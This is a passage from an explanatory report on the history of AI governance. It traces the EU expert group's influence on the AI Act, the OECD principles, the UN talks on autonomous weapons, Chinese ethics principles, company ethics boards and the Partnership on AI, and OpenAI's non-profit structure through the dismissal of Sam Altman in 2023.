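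Industry capture is a reasonable explanation for the red lines but a poor one for this passage. Smuha says the disagreement did not divide companies from everyone else. She is probably right, since Klöver and Fanta, who were much more critical of the group, also name two academics as the leading objectors. The group decided by consensus when it could, so members who found the subject embarrassing could weaken the text without a majority.

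### What became of the seven requirements

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In the accompanying memorandum, officials wrote that the minimum requirements derived from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested. Officials rarely state so directly where a law's contents came from.

The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In its second report, the group had asked for rules based on risk, as Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* noted in June 2019. The table shows what happened to each requirement. The duties listed apply to high-risk systems unless otherwise noted.

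| Requirement in the guidelines | What became a duty | What stayed voluntary or vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | No general duty to protect users' autonomy, apart from a ban on harmful manipulation |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management; suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
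| Privacy and data governance | Standards for the data used in training and testing | Privacy, which existing data protection law covers |
| Transparency | Logs, technical documents and instructions; all chatbots must disclose that they are machines | General openness about systems that are not high-risk |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data; access for disabled people | Diverse design teams and consultation, both voluntary |
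| Societal and environmental well-being | Makers of general-purpose models must document energy use | Other environmental measures, voluntary; wider effects on society, no general duty |
| Accountability | Quality controls, checks before sale, reports of serious incidents, fines | The duty to record ethical trade-offs |

Five of the seven requirements are therefore easy to recognise among the duties. Fairness remains mainly as a set of technical checks. The requirement on society and the environment, which the group added last, was reduced the most. It is much harder to write a legal test for whether a product is good for democracy than for whether a person can switch a system off, which engineers can check.

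In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that everyone covered by the Act make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, taken almost directly from the guidelines, whatever their system's level of risk. Negotiators dropped the proposal. The Act's preamble includes the seven requirements as non-binding principles, and the Act encourages companies to draw up voluntary codes based on them. A company that makes a film recommendation system, for example, can ignore most of the requirements. Even for high-risk systems, the main duties had not taken effect by November 2026.

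The Act reflects Metzinger's red lines more closely than the guidelines did. It bans social scoring. It also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as searching for a missing child. It requires disclosure of AI systems that would otherwise be hidden. It does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes military uses.

The paragraph on long-term risk had no comparable effect. The 2021 proposal had no rules for artificial general intelligence, and negotiators later added the Act's provisions on the most capable general-purpose models.

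### The case for the group

The group's defenders think critics judged it on its guidelines and overlooked its second report. Smuha points out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and argues that anyone who wanted binding ones should have complained to the Commission. In its second report, in June 2019, the group told the Commission to consider compulsory rules on record-keeping, audits and checks before use for systems that could seriously affect people's lives. The following month Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised legislation on AI.

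The response to the guidelines was also unusually warm. The Commission has about 700 expert groups and rarely endorses their reports in formal policy statements, but it endorsed this one on the day of publication, in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Renda, one of the group's 52 members, called the document "extremely ambitious" in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and singled out the trial of the checklist. New rules later built on the group's work, as Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, had strongly indicated they would (Belfield, 2020).

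When the Commission published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The bans and duties in the 2021 proposal addressed at least part of this complaint.

The guidelines didn't prevent a law, if that was what companies hoped for, but they may have delayed it. Pachl said the group had stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 to finish the ethics guidelines. It still delivered its policy report seven months later, so the pause can explain little of the five years between the guidelines and the Act.

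The EU would probably have regulated AI without the group. The European Parliament had asked for legislation on robots in 2017, and the EU's data protection law had given officials confidence that they could set rules for technology companies. Much of the Act's approach, including checks before sale, comes from older product safety laws. The group deserves more credit for the list of things a company must check than for the law's existence. That is still a larger effect than most advisory bodies have, though it concerned AI ethics much more than risks from advanced AI.

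### The OECD's definition

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) convened its own group of more than 50 experts in 2018. It adopted their principles in May 2019, a month after the European guidelines came out. Five of them concern AI systems themselves:

- they should benefit people and the planet;
- they should respect human rights and fairness;
- people should be able to understand and challenge their results;
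- they should be robust and safe;
- those who run them should be accountable.

Forty-two countries signed up to the OECD's principles, including six that were not members. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. This was fast for an agreement between rival powers. Agreement was easier because the principles required no specific action, and Smuha observed that they were too abstract to show what following them would involve.

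The similarity between the OECD's principles and the European ones is only weak evidence that the European framework was sound, though she took it as a sign that it was. Several people sat on both groups, and the Commission had a seat on the OECD's, so the two bodies would probably have agreed even if both were mistaken.

The OECD's most influential product may have been its definition of an AI system. In 2019 it defined one, roughly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of human-defined objectives. The US Congress copied this almost word for word into a law on AI research, passed as part of the defence act for 2021. The EU's first proposal for its AI Act instead used a list of programming techniques, which would have gone out of date. The final Act used a definition very close to the OECD's revised version of November 2023. The Council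 of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used the revised version in its AI treaty of 2024.

In one revision relevant to alignment, the OECD replaced "human-defined objectives" with objectives that may be "explicit or implicit". If a programmer tells a robot to maximise a score, the objective is explicit. A system that learns from examples may come to pursue an objective that nobody wrote down, and under the old wording a company could have argued that such a system was not an AI system.

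A shared definition helps companies work out which laws apply to them and helps governments compare their rules. It does not make any system safer, and without it legislators would have written their own definitions. The OECD's 2019 principles did not mention artificial general intelligence. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

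### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decisions. The issue overlaps only partly with advanced AI risk, because a cheap drone can recognise soldiers without anything close to human-level intelligence. AI researchers have nonetheless campaigned longer for a treaty on these weapons than on any other subject.

Human rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013. Late that year, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons.

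In July 2015, FLI published an open letter against autonomous weapons. Belfield counts about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers among its signatories. They argued that these weapons could become as common as Kalashnikov rifles because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials. They also argued that once a major power began building them, others would follow, and the weapons would reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive weapons beyond "meaningful human control".

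The letter can't have started the UN talks, which were already under way. Belfield argues more plausibly that researchers helped to keep the subject on the agenda by briefing diplomats and signing letters. Researchers may also have changed conduct directly. In April 2018, 50 of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected that its new centre with an arms company would work on autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said that it would not work on them, but it may never have planned to, so the boycott may not have stopped anything.

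In 2016 the treaty's members turned their informal meetings into a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. The group is a forum for diplomats, despite its name, and it decides by consensus, so any one of the treaty's 128 members can block a decision. If each member had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody would object would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. The real odds are worse for a ban, because the countries with the most advanced weapons programmes are much more likely to object.

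The group's main early achievement was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the treaty's members adopted in November 2019. The members agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, that states should consider the risk of terrorists getting hold of them, and that nobody should describe the machines as though they were human. Because the principles ban nothing, a country that was already developing autonomous weapons could accept all 11 and continue.

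In 2023 the members asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. A review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report.

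The conference settled for another two years of work. The governmental experts may now draw up an instrument, but they must also recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement". The UN's secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity, and pointed out that 163 of them had called for negotiations a month earlier at the General Assembly.

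Thirteen years after the campaign began, there is broad support for a treaty but no treaty. In 2020 Belfield thought the campaign's prospects resembled those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs at a similar stage. Those campaigns won full bans only after sympathetic governments gave up on consensus and negotiated separate treaties among themselves. Campaigners could seek the same route here, perhaps through the General Assembly, but the main military powers might then refuse to join. The convention's members have once banned a weapon before it was widely used, when they banned blinding lasers in 1995, but armies had much less use for those than they do for autonomous drones.

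### China's committee and the Beijing principles

In 2019 Chinese experts wrote about advanced AI more openly than most of these international groups. The Beijing Academy of AI published the Beijing AI Principles in May, with support from leading universities and an industry group that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The principles called for continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". A month earlier, the European experts had mentioned superintelligence only in a footnote.

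The science ministry had set up its own expert committee earlier that year under Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University. In June the committee published eight principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable and that research into the risks of more advanced AI should continue. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped to write the Beijing principles and also sat on the ministry's committee, which may explain why the two sets of principles are similar. In 2021 the committee issued more detailed ethical norms. It wrote that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time, and that AI should always remain under human control.

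None of these documents was binding. In 2022, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguished three approaches to AI governance in China. The internet regulator was writing enforceable rules for online algorithms, a state research institute was developing ways to test and certify AI systems, and the science ministry was publishing ethical principles. He considered the ministry's approach the lightest.

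China's internet regulator issued the country's first binding rules on AI, covering recommendation algorithms in 2022 and synthetic images and generative AI in 2023. Companies must register certain algorithms with the state and label synthetic content. Sheehan traced the rules mainly to the Communist Party's wish to control information online, though he found that academics and journalists had helped to shape the details. The rules barely address how to keep very capable systems under human control.

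The committee has a better claim to have influenced the ethics reviews that the science ministry and other departments introduced in December 2023. Universities and companies doing sensitive AI research must now have a review committee, and some highly autonomous decision systems need a second review by outside experts. But the government had already moved towards stricter ethics reviews across all the sciences because of a scandal in 2018, when a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies.

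## Company ethics boards and the Partnership on AI

The Chinese government now requires some companies to have an ethics review committee. Western AI companies set up theirs voluntarily, so a company usually chose who sat on its board and could close it at any time. A board's power depends on who appoints its members, what they can see and stop, and what happens when they disagree with the company.

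### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed, as part of the deal, to set up an ethics and safety board. In The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said that to the best of his knowledge Google had not made the best financial offer, and that DeepMind chose it partly because of this promise. He had not seen the details of the negotiations. If he is right, DeepMind's founders gave up money partly to get the board, so they probably wanted more from it than good publicity.

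The board may have had much more formal power than any other company board discussed here. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, The Economist's magazine, that DeepMind's founders and Google had signed an agreement giving the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Because that technology did not exist, the agreement gave the board little say over what Google did in the meantime.

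Google and DeepMind never published the names of the ethics board's members. In January 2016 Hassabis told the Guardian that the board was internal and that its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson said it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, which is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's description. DeepMind would not confirm that the board had officially met.

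The board seems to have met at least once. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a 2015 meeting at Musk's company SpaceX that Hassabis, Google's Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman attended. Musk's chief of staff recalled that Musk thought it was a sham. Musk was not a neutral judge, because by that December he and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI, a rival laboratory. This also gave Google an understandable reason not to discuss DeepMind's plans with them again. In 2015 few people both understood advanced AI and had the standing to challenge Google, and some of them were likely to become competitors.

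Bostrom defended the board's silence in 2017, saying that because the board was meant for long-term issues, it was more important to do it well than quickly. That was a fair point three years after the sale, but it became less persuasive as the years passed and outsiders still couldn't name any decision the board had made.

### The bid for independence

DeepMind's founders also tried to get legal protection from Google. The Wall Street Journal's podcast *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*, about its journalist Parmy Olson's reporting, describes years of negotiation that Google ended in April 2021. Among other things, the founders sought a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes one version of the plan, in which DeepMind would become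 a "global interest company" with independent trustees.

Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes Olson's report. In seven years, DeepMind had gone from a promise of neutral oversight to oversight by its owner. Executives can see far more than outsiders and have the authority to stop a project, but they are also the people whose decisions an ethics board is supposed to check.

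DeepMind had little leverage to bargain for independence. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. Independent trustees would have needed another funder for the research, or a promise from Google to keep paying for work it no longer controlled. The founders' best chance to demand independence was before they sold the company, when several buyers wanted it.

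Commercial pressure then pulled DeepMind closer to Google, which merged it with Google Brain in April 2023. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called the merger the latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Google's main products now depended on the laboratory, so Google could hardly give it independence.

The founders had also said that Google agreed in 2014 to keep their technology out of military use. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), by Alexander Turner, a researcher who left the company that year, recounts how he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for limits on a planned contract with the Pentagon, including ways to monitor its use of Google's AI. Turner says Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, but nobody took it up before Google signed a deal without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.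 This is one former employee's version, and he admits that readers can't check how he describes private conversations. Still, he had no independent board to appeal to, so he had to write to executives and hope for an answer.

### A panel that could speak in public

DeepMind was much more open about its health work. It appointed a separate panel of outsiders to review its projects with British hospitals, such as Streams, an app that alerted doctors to patients with kidney problems. The panel first met in June 2016. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) lists nine members, including the editor of the Lancet and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who set up the panel, promised its members would be unpaid and free to criticise the company publicly.

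Panel members evidently had access to a good deal of information. The report by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) links to DeepMind's agreements with four hospital groups and to an outside firm's review of how staff used Streams. In DeepMind's public reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the panel's "robust challenges make us better" and acknowledged that its earlier report had raised important questions about data governance.

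But the panel had no power to stop anything. Members reportedly questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to a new business, Google Health, and that the panel would end in its existing form. The company said a panel focused on Britain was unlikely to suit an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

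That reason is plausible, but the company could have widened the panel instead of closing it. Patients had particular cause to want independent scrutiny then, because Britain's data protection regulator had ruled in 2017 that one of the hospital groups broke the law by giving DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records. The panel is the best evidence that a company board can examine real documents and publish criticism, although it lasted only until the company reorganised.

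### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, having chosen all eight members itself. They included the economist Alessandro Acquisti, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the diplomat William Burns and Luciano Floridi, who was also on the European Commission's expert group. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the council would meet four times that year, discuss hard cases such as facial recognition, and offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work". Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions, but did not promise members access to unreleased products or any power to stop one.

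The council never met. Acquisti withdrew within days, writing that the council was not the right forum for him. More than 2,400 Google employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her past comments about transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying that it couldn't function as planned "in the current environment".

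The staff were protesting about a member of the council, though people often cite this episode as proof that company ethics boards are powerless. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* quotes 14 people on what had gone wrong and what Google should do next. Several criticised the choice of members. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, complained that the council had only one philosopher, which he compared to a council on law having only one lawyer. Ellen Pao, who runs a group that promotes diversity in technology companies, thought Google should have told the members who their colleagues would be.

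Only three of the 14 said that such a board needed real authority. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said it must be able to refuse projects. Rashida Richardson of AI Now wanted "real oversight authority" and public criteria for choosing members. Evan Selinger, another philosopher, wanted clear powers and standards for holding the board to account. Irina Raicu, who studies internet ethics, said that software teams change their products constantly, so a group meeting four times a year would always be late.

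Replacing James would have made Google's council less controversial but no more powerful. The protests would surely have been worse if Google had kept her and given the council a veto, because her vote would have mattered. Membership and power are therefore separate problems, but a company that gives its council real power makes it more urgent to choose the right members.

Not everybody thought the council was for show. O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* quotes Bryson, who had intended to stay. She thought political diversity on the panel made sense, and that companies worried about legal liability had a real interest in showing they had tried to build products properly. Ben Wagner, a researcher in Vienna, called such initiatives ethics washing. Both could be right, since a company can use a board as evidence of its good intentions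 whether or not it follows the board's advice.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more effective ethics board. The company appointed its members, mostly academics, police officers and civil liberties experts, showed them planned products and let them publish reports. The board's one clear success came in June 2019, when it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras and Axon agreed. In 2022 the members voted eight to four against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones in schools anyway. Nine members resigned and Axon paused the project. In late 2025 the company began testing facial recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, partly reversing its 2019 decision.

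### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to share good practice. DeepMind also took part, and Suleyman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz were the Partnership's first co-chairs. Apple joined in January 2017. Six directors from outside the founding companies joined the board that month, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union. Terah Lyons, who had worked on the Obama White House's AI report, became the Partnership's first executive director.

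The Partnership is a non-profit that relies on donations from companies and philanthropies, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*. Its chair in 2025 worked at Apple. Of the two directors who joined that year, one came from Google DeepMind and the other, Christina Colclough, runs a consultancy that advises trade unions. Its partners include frequent critics of the industry, such as AI Now, and several institutions that worry about advanced AI, such as FLI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. These groups can see what the companies choose to share, but they have no power to block a company's actions.

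Some of the Partnership on AI's early research concerned advanced AI. In 2019, two of its researchers published SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds that test for the negative side effects described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Most of its output, though, was guidance on systems already in use.

Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, its tenth-anniversary page, lists many successes. The table sorts some of them by how far their influence went.

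| Product | Result the Partnership claims | Highest level shown |
|---|---|---|
| ABOUT ML, guidance on documenting AI systems | Citations by a US national security body in 2020 and the White House in 2022 | Uptake |
| AI Incident Database, 2020 | More than 1,000 reports of AI failures | Output |
| Publication norms, 2021 | Meta cited them when it released a language model in 2022 | Uptake |
| Advice on hiring people to label data, 2021 | DeepMind adopted it in 2022 | Conduct, at one company |
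| Synthetic Media Framework, 2023 | Sixteen organisations reported on how they used it | Uptake, and perhaps conduct |
| Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment, 2023 | No adopters listed | Output |

These are the Partnership's own claims, and some are weaker than they look. It credits the 2020 citation to the "National Security Council", but it probably means the National Security Commission on AI, which was making recommendations to Congress that year. Horvitz was a member of that commission, so the endorsement wasn't fully independent. The Partnership also says that conversations among its members inspired C2PA, a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from. That may be true, but Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC were already working on the problem, so a similar standard would probably have appeared anyway.

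The guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, is the item most relevant to advanced AI. It advised companies to release the most capable models in stages and to restrict access at first. When it came out in October 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing much of this, so a company could have complied without changing anything.

### Why Access Now left

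In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership after about a year. It wrote that civil society groups had an "increasingly smaller role" and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or lead them to consult such groups systematically. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it complained that the partners disagreed too much to produce anything useful for its priorities.

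The complaint about influence is the more serious one, though a year is a short time to judge it. The disagreement over bans would have arisen even in a well-run partnership, because a body that seeks consensus between campaigners and the companies they want to restrict is unlikely to recommend those restrictions. The Partnership could take a firm position. In 2020 it publicly opposed PATTERN, the US Justice Department's tool for scoring federal prisoners' risk of reoffending, but doing so did not harm the member companies' interests.

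Three of the Partnership's founders changed their facial recognition policies in June 2020. IBM stopped selling general-purpose systems, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft refused to sell to the police until Congress passed a law. They acted during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, after years of research and campaigning by people such as Joy Buolamwini, who had shown that such systems misidentified darker-skinned women far more often than other people. The timing suggests that public pressure led to these changes within weeks, when discussions within the Partnership had not.

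In the Partnership's defence, DeepMind's adoption of the advice on data workers and the 16 reports on synthetic media suggest that members sometimes act on its guidance. Both came after Access Now left. Companies may also listen more readily to a body they belong to than to a campaigner. This argument is strongest for modest, inexpensive changes, and the Partnership lists no case in which a member cancelled or delayed a profitable product on its advice.

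For its second decade, the Partnership promises a public "Progress Hub", where organisations will record their actions, progress and outcomes. It also promises an annual report on whether those actions produce real-world results, with methods guided by a working group that includes people from outside the Partnership. This is a better plan than counting citations, but organisations with progress to report are the most likely to take part. If 30 out of 100 partners submit information and 27 of them report progress, the hub will show a success rate of 90%, but the Partnership will have evidence of progress at only 27% of its partners. It would learn more by asking every partner which decisions that partner had changed, and whether it would have made the same changes without the Partnership.

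### Company money and ethics research

Companies also paid outside academics to study AI ethics. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on the subject at the MIT Media Lab, argued in The Intercept in December 2019 that Silicon Valley promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable limits. According to Ochigame, companies supported research and discussion that favoured voluntary principles, or rules requiring technical adjustments that barely affected profits, over bans on some uses. Ochigame also argued that respected universities made this look like independent advice.

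Ochigame saw some of this work from inside, so the account is valuable but mostly limited to one laboratory and its partners. The laboratory's main AI ethics programme drew on a $27 million fund whose largest backers were Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. Hoffman and eBay's founder made their fortunes in technology, but their gifts are not quite the same as a company's research budget.

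*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies to the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies funded scientists to improve their image, steer research questions and find academics who would speak for them. Among computer science professors at four leading North American universities whose funding the Abdallas could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies.

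This shows that financial ties were common, but not that they changed anyone's conclusions. If half of all professors have such ties, a panel of eight chosen at random has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.5⁸) of including at least one professor with ties. Critics would therefore find a tie on almost any panel, whether or not industry had influenced it. Comparing the recommendations of funded and unfunded researchers working on the same question would be more informative. The tobacco comparison also has limits, since tobacco companies were hiding evidence that their product killed people, while many computer scientists take company money because they need computing power or data that universities can't afford.

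AI Now doesn't fit the theory well, because its founders worked at Microsoft and Google when they started it, yet it became one of the industry's harshest critics. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti also warned in 2020 against "ethics bashing", or dismissing moral philosophy because companies had misused the word "ethics". But researchers who depend on a company do take risks when they criticize the industry. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

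### Designing a better board

Jonas Schuett (Centre for the Governance of AI), Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out the main choices in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023): the board's responsibilities, its legal form, its members, its resources, and whether its decisions bind the company.

Binding powers matter most when a lot of money is at stake, because an advisory board can stop a product only by embarrassing the company. Suppose a company would lose $20 million from lost sales and staff departures if its board publicly condemned a product. If the members are certain to speak out, the company should drop any disputed product worth less than $20 million. If confidentiality rules cut the chance that they speak out to one in ten, the expected cost of ignoring them falls to $2 million. A board that is free to publish can therefore prevent more than one bound by confidentiality, but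 neither is likely to stop a product worth billions.

Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts, shows that a company can give away some power. Facebook put $130 million into a trust in advance, so it could not punish the board for an unwelcome ruling by cutting its budget. It also agreed to obey the board's rulings on individual posts, though the board's wider policy recommendations are only advice. Facebook could accept these terms because no single post matters much to its profits, whereas obeying a ruling on whether to release a new AI model would cost a company far more.

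Some critics doubt that better design would help much. Meg Leta Jones, a communications scholar at Georgetown, told MIT Technology Review that nobody serves on these boards full-time and that companies need determined opponents rather than friendly advisers. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left an AI company over its work for the Pentagon, told O'Brien and Lerman that governments would still have to regulate. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, was more positive about ethics initiatives but pointed out that the chief executive decides which suggestions to follow. That was true at Google, DeepMind and Axon, but at OpenAI, at least on paper, a non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive.

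## OpenAI's non-profit control, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and within five days agreed to reinstate him. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but almost all of OpenAI's employees and investors wanted him to stay. The way OpenAI had raised money since its founding left the directors with little other support.

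### A charity that needed billions

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware non-profit in December 2015, and it applied to the US tax authorities for charitable status the following year. TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance* describes the application, in which OpenAI wrote that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". OpenAI also expected no joint ventures with companies and intended to make its research freely available. Its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman.

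These statements were less binding than they sound. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises non-profits, said that an organisation may change its plans if it reports the changes in its tax returns, which OpenAI did. However, a charity must keep using its assets for its charitable purpose, and insiders may not take them for private gain.

OpenAI received roughly $130 million in donations, far less than its backers had pledged, and by 2017 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. In early 2018 Musk proposed taking control, either by holding a majority stake in a for-profit company or by merging OpenAI into Tesla, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). His co-founders refused, and he left the board.

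Sources disagree about how much Musk had given. Most reports of the later trial put his donations at $38 million, while his 2024 complaint put them at more than $44 million. OpenAI said that year that he had given less than $45 million. Musk wrote in 2023 that he had given about $100 million, but OpenAI's accounts contradict this. Each of the other figures is roughly a third of all the donations.

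### The charter

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity. It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and promised to use any influence it gained over that technology for everyone's benefit.

OpenAI's charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise addressed the fear that rivals would cut corners on safety to get ahead, and no other large AI company had made a similar one.

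The promise leaves nearly every judgement to OpenAI, however. If OpenAI's researchers privately gave a rival a 60% chance of success within two years, its leaders could still decide that the rival wasn't safety-conscious enough, or that OpenAI was just as close, and keep competing. The charter names no outside body to decide whether a rival meets the conditions, and OpenAI has never announced that one did. The promise also doesn't cover a race against a rival that OpenAI considers reckless, which would be the most dangerous kind.

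### Profits with a limit

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 to attract investors and give staff a financial stake. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, and its total had passed $13 billion by 2024, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*.

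Investors got no control in return for their money. The non-profit's board governed the company, most of the directors could not hold a stake in it, and Microsoft had no board seat. In its terms, the company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

But the non-profit had handed nearly everything else to its subsidiary. The non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings cited in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The subsidiary now employed the researchers, paid for the computers and signed the contracts. The non-profit's board could give it orders, but had almost no money or staff of its own to fall back on if the subsidiary's employees refused to follow them.

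### Five days in November

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three of them ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. Three directors had left that year and not been replaced, so dismissing Altman required four votes instead of five.

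Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner cast those votes on Friday 17 November. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

Toner gave some of the reasons in a podcast six months later. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also accused him of giving directors inaccurate information about safety procedures and of trying to push her off the board over a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

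Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he conceded that he had relied too heavily on second-hand accounts. Murati testified that Altman had deceived senior colleagues and was "creating chaos", according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. However, she had feared that OpenAI would fall apart during the crisis, and had wanted Altman to stay.

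Over the weekend, investors pressed the directors to reverse the decision. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so many employees stood to lose a great deal of money if the deal collapsed. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

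On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal. According to the letter, the directors had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of the charter, but destroying the company would have achieved little. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on, so the same people could have continued the same work at Microsoft without oversight by a non-profit.

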